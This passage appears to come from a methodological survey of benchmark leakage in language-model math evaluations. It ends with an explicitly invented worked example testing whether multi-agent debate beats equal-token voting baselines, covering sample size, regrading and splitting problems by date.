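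The model still benefited from the leaked items, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, five points more than a model with the same training but no leaked items. Wang and colleagues trace the detector's decline to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change the model. According to their analysis, clipping lets the probabilities for unleaked questions catch up with those for leaked ones. When they removed clipping, the same detector lost only 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

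Leaks at the last stage of training left even fewer signs. Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason at length and trained them on benchmark questions with solutions. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but the completion test scored 50.3%, detecting the leak no better than guessing. One likely reason is that such training teaches a model to write solutions rather than questions. A completion test on the question can miss the kind of leak that raises scores most.

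### What a positive or a negative result means

A positive completion test shows that the text of a problem, or a close copy, was in the training data, provided that the same model fails on new problems of the same kind. The evidence for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 meets this standard. ERNIE's GSM8K output is stronger evidence, because the model reproduced items without being given any part of them. Neither result shows how the text got into the training data, whether the developer knew, or how many points it added to the score. A positive result from a probability-based test alone is only a reason to suspect a leak.

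A negative test shows that one method, with one set of prompts, found no trace of leaked problems. This is some evidence against extensive copying in a base model, but very little in a model that has since been through reinforcement learning. No test of a model's behaviour can prove that no benchmark problems leaked. Publication dates provide stronger evidence, because a problem first published after the training data was fixed cannot itself have leaked, although the data may contain an older problem that closely resembles it.

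## New problems, and what leakage does to the comparison

Contests supply new problems every year, and their organisers try to make sure they are original. In the MathArena project, Balunovic and colleagues test models within hours or days of each contest, before developers could plausibly have trained on its problems.

They copy the problems from the published source, check them for errors and run every model with the settings its developer recommends. They don't try several settings and keep the best, because that would fit the model to the contest. The leaderboard can include models released after a contest, but it marks their scores with a warning. One such score is the 92.5% on the 2025 HMMT mentioned earlier, from Grok 4, which xAI released five months after the contest.

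### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

Balunovic and colleagues also compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests. One contest may be harder than the other, so they used the students' results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose ten correct answers put a student in the top 5% in 2024, and nine did so in 2025. A model that solves nine problems in 2025 should then solve about ten in 2024.

Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, often by 10 to 20 points, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview by about 40. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data. The method assumes that the students were equally strong in both years and that the same problems are hard for students and models. If those assumptions are wrong, the predictions could be off by a few points, but hardly by 40.

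A new contest can still contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. The first AIME problem, for example, asks in which bases b the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. That is the same as asking when b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is also a question on Quora. Most of the eight were easy problems that good models would have solved anyway, so the researchers think the overlap had little effect on the scores.

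### From contests to research papers

MathArena has since retired its contests. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, which leaves almost no room for higher scores. They still recommend such contests for testing smaller models and new methods.

ArXivMath replaces final-answer contests with a monthly set of questions from newly posted research papers. A language model picks papers with a suitable result and turns each result into a question with one definite answer. It then checks that the paper supports the answer and that the question doesn't give it away, and a person reviews the remaining questions. In August 2026, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. Each edition counts towards the main ranking for only three months.

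On the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8% and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 45.7%. A team built from Kimi K3.1 Pro would have plenty of room to improve, and the problems are certainly recent. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before their release as on later ones, which suggests that leakage has had little effect so far.

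### Checking the dates

Whether a problem is new depends on the model. In *Seirênes*, a paper on a training method, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare the date of each contest with the release dates of the models they started from.

| Problems | Published | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (September 2024) | Qwen3 "2507" models (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | February 2024 | older | older |
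| AIME 2025 | February 2025 | fresh | older |
| AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026 | February 2026 | fresh | fresh |

AIME 2025 is therefore free of leakage for one model but may not be for the others. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) applies the same rule to seven models and reports AIME 2026 results separately where the difference matters.

A model's release date is a safer guide than its published "knowledge cutoff" to whether it could have seen a problem in training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026. The physics olympiad took place between those dates, in July 2025, so its problems could have entered the later stages of training. The paper therefore does not rule out leakage in its own perfect score.

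Researchers who train a model further also have to check whether their training data overlaps with the test problems. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) started with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and removed those that overlapped with its training or validation data: 54 of the 60 from 2022 and 2023, none from 2024 and 2025, and one of the 15 from 2026. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, instead removed training problems that resembled AIME 2024, AIME 2025 or HMMT 2025. Both filters check only the data that researchers add, so they cannot detect problems the base model had already learned.

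A new collection can contain older problems. IMO-AnswerBench, a set of short-answer olympiad problems, is part of IMO-Bench, which appeared in November 2025, after all the models in the table. Even so, Zhang and colleagues do not assume that every problem in IMO-Bench was new.

### Rewritten problems and what a drop in score means

Researchers can also write new problems in the style of an old benchmark, or reword the old ones so that they no longer match text a model has memorised. GSM1k (2024), an early example of the first approach, is a set of new grade-school problems modelled on GSM8K. IMO-AnswerBench instead alters problems from past olympiads. In both cases, a lower score on the new version may mean that the model had memorised the old one, or that the new version is harder.

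*ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) altered 500 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and the 30 from 2024. For each problem, a language model wrote a version with a new setting, for example turning two unknown numbers into the growth rates of two plant species. Three more versions contained typing errors or irrelevant text, such as a random string of characters. The correct answer stayed the same in every version.

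Scores fell by an average of 24.9% on the older problems and 11.8% on those from 2024, relative to the original scores. Huang and colleagues conclude that problems from before 2024 had leaked. But part of the drop comes from the way they calculate the new score:

score = ½ [min(A₁, A₂, A₃) + S].

Here S is 1 if the model solves the version with the new setting and 0 if not, and the three A's are defined the same way for the other versions. The model gets credit for the A's only if it solves all three. Suppose it has memorised nothing and solves any version 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would then solve all three 51% of the time, so its score would fall from 80% to about 66%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that fails one version of a problem will often fail the others.

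The contrast between older and newer problems is better evidence. The two averages cover different models, since four weak models have no percentage for 2024. For the 12 models with both figures, the average drop is 19.8% on the older problems and 11.8% on the newer ones. The scoring rule does not obviously explain this gap, because in the simple example it penalises high scores less, and these models scored higher on the older problems. Leakage is a plausible explanation, although the newer set has only 30 problems, and Balunovic and colleagues found signs that those had leaked too.

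Other experiments show that changing the prompt can lower scores without any leakage. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write misleading hints and added them to contest problems. Gemini 3 Flash was released in 2025, so it cannot have memorised AIME 2026, but the hints lowered its score there from 93.3% to 83.3%. On AIME 2024, its score fell only from 90.0% to 84.4%. Unlike the random text in ThinkBench, these hints were designed to mislead.

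A drop in accuracy from an old contest to a new one is just as ambiguous. A model in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of those from 2025. The paper attributes the drop to harder problems, because the model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems but on only 11 of the 30 new ones, and it solved all 11. However, the model could also have finished more of the older problems because it remembered their solutions.

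The same paper cites the unfinished attempts as a sign of memorisation, because 6.6% of them were correct on the older problems and none were correct on the new ones. But only 19 attempts on the new problems were unfinished. Even if the true rate were still 6.6%, there would be a 27% chance of none of them being correct.

Researchers can separate leakage from added difficulty by rewriting fresh problems in the same way as the old ones. The drop on fresh problems measures how much harder the rewriting makes them, and any further drop on old problems is evidence of leakage. If scores do not drop, the model has probably not relied on exact wording, but it may still have learned the method from a leaked solution. Balunovic and colleagues prefer new contests for this reason.

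### Whether leakage cancels when both sides use the same model

Zhang and colleagues argue that leftover leakage should affect comparisons between methods less than it affects the scores themselves, because all the methods draw on similar data. The argument seems even stronger when a team and a single agent use the same model, since both have exactly the same memory, although they may use it differently. What follows is mostly reasoning rather than measurement.

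Leaked problems leave a team less room to improve on a single model. Suppose a single model solves 50% of fresh problems and a team solves 60%. On an older benchmark, the model reliably recalls the answers to 40% of the problems, and the rest are like the fresh ones. The single model scores 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70%, and the team scores 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76%. Leakage has raised both scores and reduced the team's gain from ten points to six.

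**Voting on partial recall.** Leakage can also increase a gain. Suppose a model cannot solve a certain problem but recalls the answer in 40% of its samples, and its wrong answers are all different. The correct answer then wins a vote whenever at least two samples contain it. For n samples and a recall rate of q, the probability is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

With nine samples and q = 0.4, this is 1 − 0.010 − 0.060 = 93%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, so voting adds 53 points on a problem that the model cannot solve. If a fifth of a benchmark consisted of such problems, they alone would add 10.6 points to the gap between a vote and a single attempt. This gain depends on the wrong answers differing from one another. If all the wrong samples gave the same answer, the vote would be right only 27% of the time.

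A voting baseline with the same number of samples gets this benefit too, so the false gain appears mainly when a team is compared with a single attempt. Debate could also benefit from partial recall in a different way. Among three agents with a 40% recall rate, at least one recalls the answer 78% of the time, but two or more do so only 35% of the time. If the one agent that remembers the answer argues for it more convincingly than the others argue for theirs, debate will beat a vote of three without reasoning any better, though it would still lose to the vote of nine.

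**Pooled training data.** A team of different models can use answers that any one of them memorised in training. If three models have each memorised a random 20% of the answers, together they cover about 49%. Real leaks overlap more than this because developers often train on the same popular web pages, but leakage can still differ widely between models, as it did between ERNIE and DeepSeek's model on GSM8K.

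Comparing a mixed team with its strongest member therefore counts answers that the other members memorized as gains from teamwork. A vote among the same models, which Ye and colleagues used, is a better baseline because both sides can then draw on the same memorized answers, although they may still differ in how well they use them.

An agent with web access can look up a solution that its model never saw in training. Using a model older than the problem therefore offers no protection if the solution was online when the experiment ran. Deep Research has found earlier versions of contest problems, so the risk is real. If the team can search and the single model cannot, the team's gain may come from finding the answer. Dekoninck and colleagues let models run code but not use the internet, because ArXivMath's source papers are public. Applying the same restriction to both the team and the single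 model would remove this problem.

Some of these effects favour the team and others favour the single model, so leakage can make a team look better or worse than it is. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Discussion led the single agent with retries on Omni-MATH. That benchmark dates from 2024 and the model, gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, so the problems could have been in its training data. Leakage may have inflated Discussion's lead or hidden part of it.

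### Comparing the gain on older and fresh problems

The most direct test is to run the same team and the same baseline on older and fresh problems of similar difficulty, and compare the two gains:

D = (team − baseline on older problems) − (team − baseline on fresh problems).

If D is close to zero, leakage probably has little net effect on the comparison, though this does not prove that nothing leaked, because opposite effects can cancel. A positive D suggests that the team's gain depends partly on leaked answers, and a negative D suggests that leakage has reduced the headroom. In the headroom example above, D is 6 − 10 = −4 points. Whatever the value of D, the gain on fresh problems is the better estimate of what teamwork adds.

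Difficulty ratings have to come from a source other than the tested model, because a model can score well on hard problems if it remembers them from a leak. They can come from student results or from the difficulty scale of the contest community Art of Problem Solving, which Epoch AI uses to group problems. By the time of GPT-5, several models scored above 95% at each level from 2 to 5, and Epoch AI's sample had only four AIME problems at level 6. The test therefore needs harder problems or weaker models.

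It also needs many problems, because D is the difference between two gains and so is noisier than either. Repeated attempts don't add problems, so significance tests should treat the problem as the unit of analysis, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does.

Part of the test may need no new model runs. MathArena publishes the individual answers of the models it evaluates, and a Stanford catalogue of its data lists 1,734 items. Where a model answered the same problem several times, researchers could compare a vote among its answers with a single attempt, using contests from before and after the model's release. This would show whether partial recall inflates the gain from voting, but not how it affects debate.

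*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports a similar breakdown by year for a training method. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME problems each version of a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 4,096 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 26 | 22 | 23 |
| The new method, with wrong drafts in the prompt | 24 | 26 | 28 |
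| Gain | −2 | +4 | +5 |

The new method helped only on the two later contests. This could be because models had little room left to improve on AIME 2024, but it could also be chance, since each gain comes from only a few problems. The measure is also lenient, because a model can guess the right AIME answer in thousands of attempts. A test that compares a team's results on older and new problems should score only the one answer the team submits.

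## A complete comparison, worked from design to verdict

The comparison and numbers in this section are invented, except where a sentence names a source. Suppose a paper reports that three copies of a model solve 68 of 100 competition problems by debating for three rounds, while the same model solves 62 in a single pass with greedy decoding. The paper concludes that debate adds six points. A second group of researchers decides to check that conclusion.

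In the original data, debate and the greedy pass had different results on only 16 problems, of which debate alone solved 11 and the greedy pass alone solved five. If each of those problems were equally likely to favor either method, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 21% of the time, so the claim needs a larger test.

### Decisions before any results

| Decision | Choice |
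|---|---|
| Claim | At equal total tokens, debate solves more problems than the same model without exchange |
| Smallest gain that matters | 3 points |
| Model | one open-weight model, released in January 2026 |
| Problems | 900 competition problems, 600 from before the release and 300 from after it |
| Main baseline | a vote that uses at least as many total tokens as the debate |
| Tuning | 12 settings for each side, tried on 300 other problems |
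| Grading | one program for all systems, with a check by people |

*PACE*, which sets out rules for testing claimed gains from multi-agent systems, also has researchers name the matched resource (here, total tokens) before they see any outcomes. Otherwise they could compare tokens, price and time afterwards and report whichever favours the multi-agent system. Naming one main baseline serves the same purpose, because a striking result is more likely to occur by chance with four baselines than with one.

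The group runs every baseline itself instead of copying published scores. For two models, Tu and colleagues found that published AIME 2024 scores differed from their own standardised reruns by 6.1 and 7.9 points, which is as large as the entire improvement claimed here. The group also runs the multi-agent system and the baselines on the same machines. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to eight points between computer clusters.

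Unequal tuning could produce a six-point gain by itself. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the temperature of nine small reasoning models, accuracy changed by up to 15 points. They recommend finding the best settings for each model separately. In this test, that means tuning the temperature and prompts separately for the vote and the debate, and spending the same amount of time on each.

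The search for settings has to use problems separate from those in the final comparison. The best of 12 equally good settings will look about 1.6 standard errors better than it really is, because it was the luckiest. *PACE* simulated a search over 20 team designs that had no real advantage. Ignoring the search led to a false win 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a procedure that allowed for it.

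### How many problems

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another. It is the term √(p(1 − p)/n) in the interval formula that Wunderlich and colleagues used. For a model that solves half of the 30 problems in an AIME contest, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about nine percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 32% to 68%. On 900 problems, with 62% solved, it falls to 1.6 points.

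Even these intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model solves all 30 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, would run from 89% to 100%.

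When two systems answer the same problems, a paired test uses only the problems on which they differ. Let b be the number of problems that only the debate solves and c the number that only the baseline solves. Then

lead = (b − c)/n,

standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

The number of problems needed depends on d, the share of problems on which the systems differ, and on δ, the gain to be detected:

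n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a true gain of size δ in four out of five experiments. Debate and a vote of nine differ on 10% of the 300 tuning problems. Detecting a three-point gain therefore requires 7.84 × 0.10/0.0009, or about 870 problems, so the group collected 900. Detecting a one-point gain would require about 7,800.

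The systems may differ on many more problems than that. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared agent set-ups on customer-service tasks. In one run, the set-ups got different results on 32% of tasks, even though the mechanism that distinguished them was not yet active. At that rate, detecting a five-point gain takes about 1,000 tasks.

The 900 problems must also be separate problems, because ten versions each of 90 problems would give the group less evidence. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of such repetition on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of grade-school questions from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much one model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants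 each of ten templates.

### What repeated runs can do

A model that samples its answers will score differently each time it takes the same test. Researchers often call this seed variance, after the number that starts the random sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% over ten runs on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their models, but a score based on 30 independent answers cannot have a standard deviation much above nine points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. The largest standard deviation for this contest in their table of ten-run results is 8.9 points.

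This variation is large enough to create false gains. Open-RS is a set of three models trained further from that same DeepSeek model, and its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the reruns, the three averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, and none scored significantly above the original model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on contests this small.

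Repeating the test cannot remove the noise that comes from the choice of problems. In Miller's analysis, if a model answers each problem K times,

variance of the score = (variance between problems + sampling variance/K)/n.

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. For the DeepSeek model, the formula for a single run gives a standard error of 8.3 points. Subtracting the run-to-run variance leaves a standard error of about 6.7 points, which comes from the contest's particular set of 30 problems. Ten runs reduce the standard error from 8.3 to 6.9, and no number of runs could bring it below 6.7.

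Error bars that cover only repeated runs can therefore be misleadingly small. *HintMR* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model hints written by GPT-5.2 and ran each test eight times, with standard errors of at most 1.6 points. The hints raised accuracy from 18.1% to 46.6% on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 it went from 9.2% to 8.3%. Harder problems in 2025 or leaked problems in 2024 might explain the difference, but no one could have predicted it from the error bars.

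Repeated answers help more in a paired comparison, where much of the noise from the choice of problems cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on MATH-500 the remaining problem noise is typically less than half the noise from sampling answers, so averaging many answers can more than halve the total noise. In Miller's example with 198 problems, going from one answer per problem to ten reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6, and detecting a three-point gain would take 969 problems. For the same number of attempts, it is better to try 900 problems once each than 90 problems ten times each.

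A multi-agent system with a trained component, such as Ye and colleagues' network that chooses what each debater reads, also needs its training repeated with different seeds. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on its own majority answers changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three training seeds. The invented debate involves no training, so the group can skip this step.

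### The baselines in order

In each attempt, a model reads a 200-token problem and writes 1,800 tokens on average. In the second and third rounds, every debater also reads the other two agents' latest solutions, so the debate uses 39,600 tokens per problem.

| System | Solved | Accuracy | Total tokens per problem | Only debate right | Only baseline right | Debate's lead in points (95% interval) |
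|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 612 | 68.0% | 39,600 | | | |
| Greedy pass | 558 | 62.0% | 2,000 | 102 | 48 | 6.0 (3.4 to 8.6) |
| Vote of 9 | 600 | 66.7% | 18,000 | 51 | 39 | 1.3 (−0.7 to 3.4) |
| Vote of 20 | 606 | 67.3% | 40,000 | 47 | 41 | 0.7 (−1.4 to 2.7) |
| One longer attempt | 603 | 67.0% | 12,000 | 63 | 54 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The reported gain is real. Debate scores six points higher than a greedy pass, and the interval for that difference is well above zero. Debate also uses about 20 times as many tokens.

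A vote over nine answers, the same number the debate used, accounts for 4.7 of the six points. The other 1.3 points do not show that exchange helped, because the debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. Under the rule in *PACE*, a team can claim a gain only over a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resource. A baseline that used no more and did at least as well counts against the claim. If the vote had matched or beaten the debate, the group could have stopped here.

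According to *PACE*, a vote needs 9 + 12r samples to use as many tokens as a debate with three agents and three rounds, where r is the fraction of a sample's tokens that the model writes. Here r is 0.9, which gives 19.8 samples, so the group uses 20. Against that vote, debate's lead falls to 0.7 points, or six problems.

The group runs the vote of 20 again with new samples to see how large a lead chance alone can produce. It solves 611 problems, five more than the first time, which is almost as large as the gap between the vote and the debate. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found a larger gap between two of their set-ups, a statistically significant 18 points on 100 tasks, before either had any information to share. In a second run, the difference was three points in the other direction.

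*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how well models count objects in images, measured how much scores vary between runs before comparing models. It ran every model three times and found a standard deviation σ of 0.70 points. It treats two single runs as different only if their scores are more than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 1.9 points, apart. This threshold accounts for variation between repeated runs on the same images, but not for variation due to the choice of images.

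**One longer attempt** lets the model write as many tokens in a single solution as the whole debate uses, but the model usually stops much earlier, averaging 12,000 tokens. It solves 603 problems. The debate solves slightly more but uses more than three times as many tokens, so this comparison cannot establish a gain either.

### Regrading and splitting by date

The group now reads both answers to the 88 problems on which the debate and the vote of 20 differ, without knowing which system wrote which. The program had rejected seven correct answers from the vote and three from the debate, mostly because of unusual notation. Checking only the debate's wins would have been unfair because it could only have reduced the debate's lead. After the corrections, the debate has solved 615 problems and the vote 613.

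The program could also have made errors on the 247 problems where it marked both systems wrong. The group reads a random 100 of these and finds none where exactly one system was right. With 95% confidence, the 247 include no more than about six such problems, which would shift the difference in scores by 0.7 points if they all favoured the same system.

Of the original 54-problem lead, nine votes accounted for 42 problems, the additional votes for six, and grading errors for four. That leaves a lead of two problems, or 0.2 points.

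The last step is to compare older and fresh problems, in case leaked answers are hiding a gain or creating one.

| Problems | Number | Only debate right | Only vote right | Debate's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model's release | 600 | 24 | 28 | −0.7 (−3.0 to 1.7) |
| After the release | 300 | 16 | 10 | 2.0 (−1.3 to 5.3) |
| All | 900 | 40 | 38 | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.1) |

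These results don't establish that debate helps on new problems or that leakage had hidden the benefit. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur by chance about a third of the time. Debate's lead on older problems minus its lead on fresh ones is −2.7 points, with an interval from −6.7 to 1.4, which includes zero. If the true gain on fresh problems were two points, the group would need about 1,700 fresh problems for an 80% chance of detecting it.

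### What the group may conclude

An interval that includes zero rules out any gain large enough to matter if it is narrow, but a wide one means the test was too small to tell. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's test of whether sharing past failures helped their agents recover was too small. Only 8 to 17 tasks separated any two set-ups, so they reported "no detectable effect at this power" and did not claim that sharing was useless. By the rule in *PACE*, 109 of the 516 multi-agent configurations it collected from published studies are also undetermined.

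With three points as the smallest gain that matters, the possible results justify these conclusions:

| Result | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| The team has only beaten a greedy pass or another cheaper baseline | "Debate beats a cheaper baseline. Whether exchange helps at equal cost is undetermined." |
| Against an equal-token vote, the whole interval is above zero | "Debate solved more of these problems than a vote with at least as many total tokens." |
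| The interval includes zero but ends below three points | "We found no clear gain, and a gain of three points or more is unlikely." |
| The interval includes both zero and three points | "Undetermined. The test cannot distinguish no gain from a gain that matters." |
| The whole interval is below zero | "Debate solved fewer of these problems than a vote with no more total tokens." |

The third and fifth conclusions require a baseline that used no more tokens than the debate, but the 20-sample vote used 1% more. The group therefore recounts the votes without the last sample, which reduces token use to 38,000. The 19-sample vote solves 612 problems after regrading, so the extra 1% does not affect either conclusion.

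For all 900 problems, the third wording applies. The upper end of the interval is 2.1 points, and would be 2.8 even if the remaining grading errors all favoured debate. For the 300 fresh problems, the verdict is "undetermined". Both verdicts hold for this model, this form of debate and a budget in total tokens. The original paper may still report that its debate beats a greedy pass by six points, provided that it also reports the score of a vote of 20.
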